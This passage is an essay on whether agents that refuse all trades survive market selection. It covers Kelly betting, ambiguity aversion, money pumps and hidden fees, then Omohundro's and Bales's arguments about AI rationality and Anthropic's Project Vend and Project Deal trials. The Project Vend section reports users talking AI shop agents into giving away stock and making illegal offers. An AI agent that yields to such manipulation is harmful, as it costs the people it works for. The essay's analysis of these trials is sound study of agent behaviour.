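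However, a refuser can't use trade to insure against a bad harvest. Suppose Jones grows ten baskets of food in a wet year and two in a dry one, and both kinds of year are equally likely. Her neighbour grows two in a wet year and ten in a dry one, so they could insure each other and each have six every year. If Jones refuses, she still averages six baskets but gets only two in a dry year. If she needs three to live, she will die in the first dry year unless she has stored food from a wet one.

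A refuser with no harvest fares worse. Blume and Easley describe another economy in which people start with some wealth, receive nothing later, and can carry wealth forward only by betting on a coin. A correct bet pays back twice the stake, so someone who bets half her savings on heads and half on tails is certain to get them back. A refuser would decline both bets, eat what it could on the first day and have nothing on the second. An agent in the real world could hold cash instead, but inflation would slowly erode its value.

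### High returns and survival

Holding cash can be better for survival than betting boldly. Suppose a coin lands on heads 60 per cent of the time and a correct bet pays double. On every toss, each bettor splits all her wealth between heads and tails.

| Share staked on heads | Average return per toss | Long-run growth per toss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 60% | +4% | +2% |
| 90% | +16% | −25% |
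| 100% | +20% | Loses everything on the first tails |

The last bettor will almost certainly be ruined, but she has the highest average return because of a tiny chance that she will become enormously rich. The growth column multiplies the results of many tosses instead of averaging them. By that measure, the best strategy is matching the bets to the probabilities, which economists call the Kelly rule.

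In 1992, Blume and Easley showed that if one trader's rule makes her share of total wealth compound at a higher average rate than anyone else's, she eventually owns everything. She may not be the most rational trader. They also found that some investors who maximise expected utility follow rules with low growth, and can lose out to people whose rules no rational investor would choose. Becoming an expected-utility maximiser therefore doesn't guarantee an agent's survival.

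A refuser that holds its money as idle cash does as well as the bettor in the top row. It falls behind the Kelly bettor by about 2 per cent a toss, but it outlasts any bettor who stakes more than about 70 per cent on heads.

### When people can't bet on everything

The theorem about beliefs can fail if markets are incomplete. Blume and Easley give an example with two investors who can buy only one asset. The informed investor knows that the asset will double her money each period, while the optimist wrongly believes that it will triple his. Given their preferences, the informed investor saves a quarter of her wealth each period and the optimist saves three eighths.

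Both earn the same return, but the optimist saves more, so his wealth grows by half relative to the informed investor's each period. If they start with equal wealth, she holds about 2.5 per cent of their combined wealth after nine periods and about one part in 2,200 after nineteen. She saves exactly as much as she wants to at the true return, so she isn't making a mistake. She could profit from his error by selling him a ticket that paid only when the asset tripled, but there is no market for such tickets.

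Guerdjikova and Quiggin (2019) study a case closer to refusal, in which some agents can trade fewer assets than others. For example, one agent might be able to insure against rain but not against different amounts of rain, while another could do both. All the agents survive if they have correct beliefs and the same discount factor, and if each agent's options are a coarser or finer version of the next agent's. Limited trading by itself therefore doesn't drive agents out of the market, although even the most restricted agents in this model may do some trading.

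Restrictions can also protect people from their own beliefs. Alice and Bob both welcome their bets on the weather because each expects to win, but they can't both be right. In *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) propose a way to rank markets when people disagree like this, and describe circumstances in which borrowing limits or transaction costs are desirable. A borrowing limit could stop Bob from selling all his future harvests but still let him buy an umbrella.

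### Investors who stay out because the odds are unclear

An investor who follows maximin may also stay out of a market. If her admissible probabilities of rain run from 10 to 80 per cent, she won't pay more than 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, or sell one for less than 80 cents. At any price in between, she doesn't trade, just like a refuser.

Condie (2008) studied market selection among maximin traders. In *Survival with ambiguity*, Guerdjikova and Sciubba (2015) consider investors with a smoother dislike of unclear odds, and find that their survival depends partly on whether society as a whole faces risk. If total output is steady, these investors can insure themselves completely. Someone who will have six baskets of food whatever the weather doesn't need to know the chance of rain. The insured investors survive and behave just like expected-utility maximisers with correct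 beliefs. But they have to buy insurance, which a refuser never does.

If total output is risky and the odds stay unclear, nobody can insure everyone, and who survives depends on investors' exact preferences. Guerdjikova and Sciubba find that some ambiguity-averse investors then drive out expected-utility maximisers who have correct beliefs. These investors mind unclear odds less as they grow richer, and their "prudence", roughly the tendency to save more when the odds are unclear, is more than twice their aversion to ambiguity. They may win because they save more, which is also how a thrifty Bob could outlast Alice. Investors whose aversion stays constant or rises with wealth don't survive if total output is risky.

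*Ambiguity Preferences and Portfolio Choices* (2019) compares survey answers about ambiguity with records of people's investments. Ambiguity-averse investors held too much domestic stock and diversified less. They took more risk and earned higher returns on average, which the paper presents as evidence that markets need not drive them out. A high average return is weak evidence of survival, since the coin bettor who staked 90 per cent on heads also had one. These investors also held risky assets, so we can infer little from their results about people who hold none.

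### How competition protects people from exploiters

Economists use money pumps to argue that people with odd preferences hardly matter in markets. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, distinguishes two versions of the argument. In the first, exploiters bankrupt these people, who then have little influence on the economy. In the second, we rarely see people trade themselves into poverty, so few can have preferences that would lead them to do it.

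Competition between sellers can prevent the losses that both versions assume will follow from odd preferences. Suppose you think that eating an apple will save your life, and would pay $10 million for one. You can still buy it at the ordinary price, because any seller who asked for more would lose you to another. Your mistake becomes expensive only if you think that only one farmer's apples will save you, and the farmer knows you think so.

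Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove that no consumer in their competitive economy ever makes a series of trades that strictly reduces her endowment. This holds even if her preferences change over time and she predicts her own behaviour badly.

Laibson illustrates the result with a consumer called Naif, who has three units of food for day 1, two for day 2 and one for day 3. Naif always cares twice as much about the present day as about each later day, but he wrongly expects to weigh days 2 and 3 equally once day 2 arrives. His satisfaction with a day's food is the logarithm of the amount. A monopolist can offer him one trade on day 1 and another on day 2, each just good enough for him to accept. If several traders compete instead, he can trade one day's food for an equal amount on another day.

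| | Food with a monopolist (days 1, 2, 3) | Food with competing traders (days 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After trading on day 1 | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After trading on day 2 | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

On day 1, Naif plans to eat equal amounts on days 2 and 3. On day 2, he wants to eat more that day, so he trades away some of day 3's food. With the monopolist, he ends up with less food on every day and loses about a third of a unit in total. With competing traders, he changes his mind in the same way, but his second trade reverses the first and he loses nothing. Refusing every trade would therefore save Naif about 6 per cent of his food in the monopolist's market and nothing in the competitive one.

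### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem assumes that preferences are time-separable, meaning that at any moment a consumer's satisfaction is the sum of separate amounts for each date. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* gives another condition under which a consumer whose tastes change is also safe in a market. But Jones's preferences form a cycle at a single moment, so no such sum describes them.

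Competition would still help Jones, because Mr Whippee would have to cut his fee if a rival offered the same swaps for less. But if each swap costs the seller ten cents to handle, competition can lower the fee only to ten cents. Jones would then still lose thirty cents a round, even though none of it is profit.

Handling costs also matter for consumers whose tastes change. In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that agents can lose money through a series of trades when trading is costly, but that this is plausible only if they misjudge their own future behaviour. Naif misjudges his, and would pay for two trades that return him to where he began.

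A consumer can also become worse off without losing any food overall. Suppose Naif starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units of food for days 1, 2 and 3, and ends up with 3, 2 and 1 in the competitive market. The total is still six, so nobody has pumped him. But on each of the three days, he would have preferred the food he started with to what he ends up eating.

Laibson shows that accurate self-knowledge doesn't prevent this. Even if the consumer foresees that she will move food from day 3 to day 2, refusing to trade on day 1 won't preserve her holdings, though refusing on all three days would. She could also buy a contract on day 1 that fixes what she eats, but it would have to allow for emergencies, and other traders could undo it by offering her new terms.

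### When competing lenders offer a bad loan

Competition can also fail to protect people who sign long contracts. Heidhues, Köszegi and Murooka, in *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets*, describe lenders whose competition for borrowers leaves them with no profit. The borrower chooses a loan in January and repays it in February and March. Suppose repaying x hundred dollars in one month takes effort and causes discomfort, a burden equivalent to losing x²/2 hundred dollars. In January she gives the burdens of both months equal weight, but in February she will give March's burden half as much weight as February's.

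If she knows this about herself, she borrows $200 under a contract that makes her repay $100 each month. Each repayment causes her discomfort equivalent to losing $50, so she gains $100 overall.

If she is even slightly overconfident, lenders offer her $300, which she can repay with either $173 in February or $100 in February and $200 in March. In January she expects to take the first option and gain $150. In February, however, both options seem to involve $150 worth of discomfort, so a tiny improvement in the slower one makes her choose it. The lender gets back exactly $300. Her repayments cause her $250 worth of discomfort, which leaves her with a gain of $50.

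She is still $50 better off than a refuser, who gets no loan. But if in February she counted only a third of the discomfort of March's repayment, lenders would offer her $400, and she would repay $100 and then $300. These repayments would cause her $500 worth of discomfort, so she would do better to refuse the loan. Lenders make no profit from her either way, so the absence of large profits in a market doesn't show that its customers are safe.

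The loan is exclusive, so the borrower can't turn to a rival in February. But exclusive contracts can also help. Gottlieb and Zhang (2021), in *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents*, find that the harm from overvaluing the present disappears as contracts become very long, even for consumers who don't foresee their own behaviour. The harm remains if firms can't offer exclusive contracts or don't know how strongly their customers favour the present.

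Hidden prices cause a different problem. Laibson, who found a printer that cost $29.99 but would use $2,400 worth of ink over four years, explains why a rival can't always win customers by being honest. Suppose a bank account costs $100 a year to provide, and half of the customers pay $60 a year in unexpected fees. Competing banks charge $70 for the account and make up the rest from the fees. Careless customers pay $130. If a customer avoids the fees with $10 worth of effort, the account costs her $80 in all, so she has no reason to move to an honest bank that charges $100. A refuser avoids the fees but also misses out on an account that costs a careful customer less than it costs the bank to provide.

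Competition returns all the profit from hidden fees to customers in this example, but Heidhues and colleagues point out that it can't always do so. If the fees were large enough, banks would have to pay people to open accounts in order to return all the profit, and some people would open them just to collect the money. Banks therefore stop lowering the price before that point and keep the remaining profit, even if they have many competitors.

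### When selection punishes refusal

Four conditions make a refuser more likely to disappear. It can survive some of them alone, but they are more dangerous together.

- *Total resources are fixed.* Other agents can then grow only by taking a larger share of what exists. A refuser that owns its land can keep it by declining to sell, but one that fishes in a shared lake will catch less when its neighbours buy bigger boats.
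- *The refuser depends on other people's goods.* A farmer with a well and her own seed can live without trading, as the loners in the public goods models live on their fixed income. A tenant or a patient can't.
- *Others can copy or replace it.* Refusers may give up refusing when they see traders grow rich, or become less reluctant with practice, as List's card traders did. Blume and Easley suggest that people may learn from each other faster than wealth changes hands in slow markets, such as housing in a small town. A firm that declines every offer can also change if its shareholders sell to somebody who replaces the managers.
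- *The process lasts a long time.* If an agent starts with half of the total and grows more slowly than the rest by g per period, its share falls to 1 per cent after ln(99)/g periods. That is 92 periods for a gap of 5 percentage points and 460 for a gap of 1 point. A person who refuses all trades for sixty years, with a gap of 1 point a year, still has 35 per cent of the total at the end.

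## Whether competition would remove refusal from AI systems

A firm that declines every offer may get new managers who drop the policy. An AI system might also rewrite the preferences that made refusal attractive to it. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves and to approximate rational economic agents. He calls these tendencies drives and expects them to appear unless something explicitly counteracts them.

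### From wasted resources to self-repair

Omohundro's argument starts with a system that has a goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it. His example is a chess-playing robot that can change its own software. A better algorithm would help it in every later game, so it has a strong reason to look for one. But a change that subtly altered its goals would do damage for just as long, so it first needs to know exactly what its goals are. If it also plays draughts, it has to decide how much each game matters, which it can record in a utility function.

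In a talk published by Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. She drives in circles, wasting time and energy even if nobody is trying to exploit her. Others can also make money by finding and exploiting such cycles, which adds to the waste. Markets and natural selection therefore push agents towards consistency, but only where competitors are already exploiting a weakness.

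A self-improving system can go further by examining its own design for weaknesses that nobody has found yet. Omohundro expects it to try to remove them all, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". If it succeeds, it will behave like an expected-utility maximiser.

### Stopping the losses without the repair

A system with cyclic preferences could refuse every trade instead of changing its preferences, and it would then lose nothing to exploiters. This wouldn't help Omohundro's traveller, though, because driving to Chicago isn't a trade. She could still drive in circles until she ran out of fuel, so she would also need a rule against moving.

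Once a system stops its losses to exploiters by refusing trades, its only reason to repair its preferences is the gains it forgoes, but these may be large. Suppose an AI agent with cyclic preferences buys parts for a factory and receives 1,000 offers a year. Regular suppliers make 900 offers, each worth $1 to the factory. Strangers make the other 100, of which half are also worth $1 and half are money pumps that cost $4 each. With consistent preferences, the agent would accept all the good offers, avoid the pumps and earn $950 a year.

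| Policy before the repair | Earned in a year | What the repair would add |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every offer | $750 | $200 |
| Refuse every offer | $0 | $950 |
| Refuse only strangers | $900 | $50 |

Refusing everything makes the repair more attractive in this example. If honest trades bring in G a year and money pumps take L, the repair is worth L a year to an agent that accepts everything and G to one that refuses everything. Refusing everything therefore weakens the reason for repair only if L is greater than G. Refusing only strangers weakens it much more. If the repair cost $100, an agent that accepts everything or refuses everything should pay for it, but one that refuses only strangers should not.

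A system might also hesitate to change itself. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) argues that an AI able to improve itself would have reason to fear more capable systems, including the one it would become. The reasons are mostly the same ones humans have to be wary of advanced AI. The paper concludes that self-improvement is less likely than most people assume. Removing one preference cycle is a smaller step than building a more capable system, so the fear may be weaker there. Still, a system that isn't sure how removing the cycle would affect its goals can avoid that risk by adopting a refusal rule instead.

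### Why designers want more than safety

*Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (Omohundro, 2013), a later version of the argument, gives designers a larger role. It describes Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming missiles. Each interception uses two interceptors at $50,000 each, while many of the incoming missiles cost a few hundred dollars and are inaccurate. The control system therefore has to compare the expected harm from each missile with the $100,000 it costs to stop it.

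Suppose a missile has a 2 per cent chance of doing $20 million of damage. The expected harm is $400,000, which is more than an interceptor costs, so the defence system should fire. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, the expected harm is $20,000, which is less than an interceptor costs, so the system should let the missile fall. Designers want consistent decisions because inconsistent ones waste interceptors or lose lives, whether or not anyone exploits the inconsistency. The same reason counts against a system that never fires an interceptor.

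Full rationality costs too much to compute, however. If a system can receive S different inputs and take A different actions at each of N steps, Omohundro puts the work of finding the best action in proportion to

N × S^N × A^N.

With ten inputs, ten actions and ten steps, that comes to 10²¹ calculations. A computer doing a billion a second would need about 32,000 years. Omohundro therefore expects systems to approximate rational choice as well as their resources allow. The simplest would have fixed responses, and more powerful ones would add learning, memory, deliberation and eventually self-improvement.

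Blanket refusal is a fixed response that takes almost no computation, so it could suit a very limited system that can't tell good offers from bad ones. As computing becomes cheaper, so does examining offers, and the system gives up more by not examining them.

### Bales's doubts about full consistency

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines a version of the argument that doesn't depend on systems repairing themselves, because he thinks it's unclear whether they would. This version is about artificial general intelligence, by which he means AI at least roughly comparable to humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The argument is that an agent can be exploited unless it satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, and that artificial general intelligence won't be exploitable, so it will behave like an expected-utility maximiser.

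Bales rejects both premises. The first fails because nobody has found a true money pump for the continuity axiom. An agent that violates it may pay a penny to avoid an arbitrarily small risk, but it gets a little safety in return, so its loss isn't guaranteed.

Three pressures support the second premise. Developers work to make AI systems more capable. They keep and deploy the most capable ones, which also attract the most money. And AI helps to improve later systems. If exploitability makes a system less capable, all three should make exploitable systems rarer. Bales accepts that they tend to do this but doubts that they would eliminate exploitable systems.

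He points out that company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can give a board cyclic preferences even if each director's preferences are consistent. Either exploiters rarely take advantage of this or the benefits of majority voting outweigh the losses. Democracies can be in a similar position when successive governments want different things.

Bales also suggests that more intelligent agents may find it harder to keep their preferences consistent, because they draw finer distinctions and so have more preferences. *Utility Engineering* gives some reason to doubt this for language models, since it found that cyclic preferences were very rare in the largest models it studied.

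Immunity to exploitation may bring little benefit. It doesn't help an agent that nobody would have exploited anyway. An exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the right goods. If the agent's preference cycle includes a rare mineral, for instance, only someone with access to that mineral can money-pump the agent. Bales notes that an adversary who obtained an AI's source code might find some kinds of exploitation easier. But even an agent with consistent preferences can fall for a fraud, give in to a threat or lose money to someone who understands the stock market better.

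Consistency also has drawbacks. Developers could put the same effort into something else, such as teaching the system about the stock market. Exact consistency takes a lot of computation, although approximate consistency takes less. And an AI that helps to train its successor may not want the successor's preferences to be consistent if its own aren't.

Suppose, for example, that Jones could design a successor that shared all her ice cream preferences except the one for vanilla over chocolate. The successor would like chocolate best, then strawberry, then vanilla, and would pay a dollar to swap vanilla for chocolate. Jones values vanilla $1.50 more than chocolate, so she would count each swap as a loss of $2.50, including the dollar paid. The loss matters only if she cares which flavour her successor has.

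Bales concludes that the costs of full immunity to exploitation probably outweigh the benefits. He defends the weaker claim that advanced AI will come closer to being unexploitable than it otherwise would, especially in situations that it meets often and that carry a serious risk of exploitation.

### What this implies for refusal

Bales is weighing consistency, not refusal, and the two protect an agent in different ways.

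| | Making preferences consistent | Refusing every trade |
|---|---|---|
| Money pumps | Prevents them | Prevents them |
| Fraudulent offers and better-informed traders | Doesn't prevent losses | Prevents losses |
| Threats | Doesn't prevent losses | Doesn't prevent losses |
| Effort and computing | Can be very expensive | Almost free |
| The agent's preferences | Must change if they are cyclic | Can stay the same |
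| Gains from trade | Can collect them | Gives them all up |

Refusal does better than consistency in three of the six rows, and an adversary who read a refuser's source code would find no series of trades it would accept. But the last row is likely to matter most to developers and buyers, who choose systems for what they can do. A company that used an AI agent to buy parts would soon notice if the agent never bought any, and could replace it the same day. An agent with cyclic preferences might work for years without meeting anyone who exploited them. The pressures Bales describes should therefore remove blanket refusal from such jobs sooner than they remove inconsistency.

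A system whose job involves no trade, such as a program that translates documents, loses nothing by refusing to buy things, and its owner may prefer that it refuse. It can turn down every trade and still have what it needs because its owner buys its computers and electricity.

Selective refusal fits Bales's weaker conclusion well. The factory's agent that declined offers only from strangers was cautious where exploitation was most likely and gave up just $50 a year, so competition would put little pressure on it to change.

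An AI could also maximise expected utility and still refuse to trade. Bales points out that any behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function. Someone who pays a penny for each swap, from an apple to a banana to a carrot and back to an apple, might want a banana first, then a carrot, then an apple. Similarly, a refuser maximises a utility function that gives it a point for every offer it declines. To predict that an AI won't be a refuser, one also has to argue that it will want things that trade can provide. Bales thinks that evidence about current training methods, or reasons to expect simple utility functions, might help to show which utility functions are likely.

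### Whether capable systems would leave free gains

AI researchers disagree about how far capable systems will go to collect gains. Some expect sufficiently capable AI to take free valuables, because it will value the resources and look for a way to get them, as Alice and Bob could have done with their peppers and mushrooms.

Others think real systems usually meet only the weaker condition of being hard to pump. On this view, markets and bacteria are a better guide to how AI will behave than a theory of ideal agents.

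Someone who expects very capable AI to take every sure gain can still accept that many current systems are worse at collecting sure gains than at avoiding money pumps. The two sides disagree about whether greater capability closes this gap.

For an AI made of many parts, whether competition would remove refusal may depend on how the parts reach decisions. Suppose a company uses several AI agents with different goals, and any of them can veto a deal. If each agent independently vetoes 10 per cent of deals, the share that gets through n agents is 0.9ⁿ.

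| Agents with a veto | Deals that go through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 50 | 0.5% |

A company of fifty agents, each with a veto, refuses almost every trade, even though no single agent refuses many. The agents could avoid this by compensating one another, or the company could replace the vetoes with a single budget and a single measure of profit. A capable system would have good reason to suggest either change. But the company's owners might prefer to keep the vetoes if they worry more about one bad deal than about many missed ones.

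### An AI shopkeeper that gave too much away

Some companies have let AI agents trade with real people. These trials test bargaining and resistance to manipulation, not money pumps.

In 2025, Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7, one of Anthropic's models, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. The model, nicknamed Claudius, managed the stock and set the prices. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes its instructions, which were to make a profit by buying popular products from wholesalers, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers through Slack, a workplace messaging service.

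The shop lost money over its month-long trial. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* attributes the loss to low prices and discounts. A reserve margin would have helped with the low prices, since a shop that refuses to sell anything below cost can't lose money on a sale. The bankruptcy rule worked more like a trading budget, because it limited Claudius's total losses but didn't make any single sale profitable.

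Anthropic kept the shop open for a second phase, giving Claudius better tools, including customer-tracking software, and adding an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, Seymour Cash set business goals and approved strategies. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. This is one small example of how developers respond to an agent that accepts too much. Anthropic made the agent more selective, because a shop that refused every sale would have been useless.

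Fewer discounts don't necessarily mean more profit. Suppose a drink costs the shop $1 and sells for $3. If Claudius gives a $1 discount to someone who would have paid full price, the shop loses $1 of profit. If he refuses the discount to someone who would pay only $2, the shop also loses $1. The accounts would show the discount but not the lost sale. To know whether the stricter Claudius refused too often, one would need to know what the customers he turned away would have paid.

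Manipulation remained a problem as the project spread to other offices and to newsrooms. The OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) reports that users talked the agents into giving away stock and making illegal offers, and that losses exceeded $1,000. The OECD labels this summary AI-generated, so it is weaker evidence than a report from the people who ran the machines. The losses also don't show that the agents had inconsistent preferences, since an agent with consistent preferences can still fall for a lie.

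### AI agents on both sides of the deal

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a larger experiment, *Project Deal*, in which Claude agents represented both buyers and sellers for a week in a marketplace for Anthropic's employees. According to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace*, Claude first interviewed each participant about what they wanted to buy and sell, their target prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. The agents then wrote listings, haggled and closed deals on their own, and the employees exchanged the real goods afterwards.

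The 69 participants had $100 each to spend. Their agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 per deal. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports more than 500 listed items. If each deal covered one item, more than 300 items didn't sell.

The agents didn't necessarily miss 300 good trades. An old lamp may stay unsold because nobody will pay a price its owner would accept. But some of the unsold items may have had a willing buyer whose agent held out for too low a price or never found the listing. The number of deals and the total amount spent don't distinguish these cases.

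Anthropic also compared stronger and weaker models by running four versions of the marketplace. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic ran a pilot called Project Deal where AI agents represented employees* (2026) reports that people with more advanced models got objectively better results, and that those who did worse didn't appear to notice. This is a reason to want a better agent, but not necessarily to refuse trades. Suppose Jones values her bicycle at $25, and a weak agent sells it for $27 when a strong one could have got $38. She is still $2 better off than if she had refused to sell. She would do worse than by refusing only if the agent sold the bicycle for less than $25, or bought something for more than it was worth to her.

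In a survey afterwards, 46 per cent of participants said they would pay for a similar service, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Ran Strange AI Marketplace With Agents Buying And Selling*. This suggests that many thought they had gained from the trades. But people who can't tell that their agent got a worse deal than others did may misjudge how much they gained.

The main results of these trials are deals made and money lost, and they don't include the total value agents lost by declining deals. Project Deal came close to collecting the data needed to calculate it, because Claude asked participants for target prices, but a target is usually more ambitious than the worst price someone would accept. An experimenter who also privately recorded each seller's lowest acceptable price and each buyer's highest could add up the gains from every possible sale that didn't happen, counting each item and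 each buyer's money only once.
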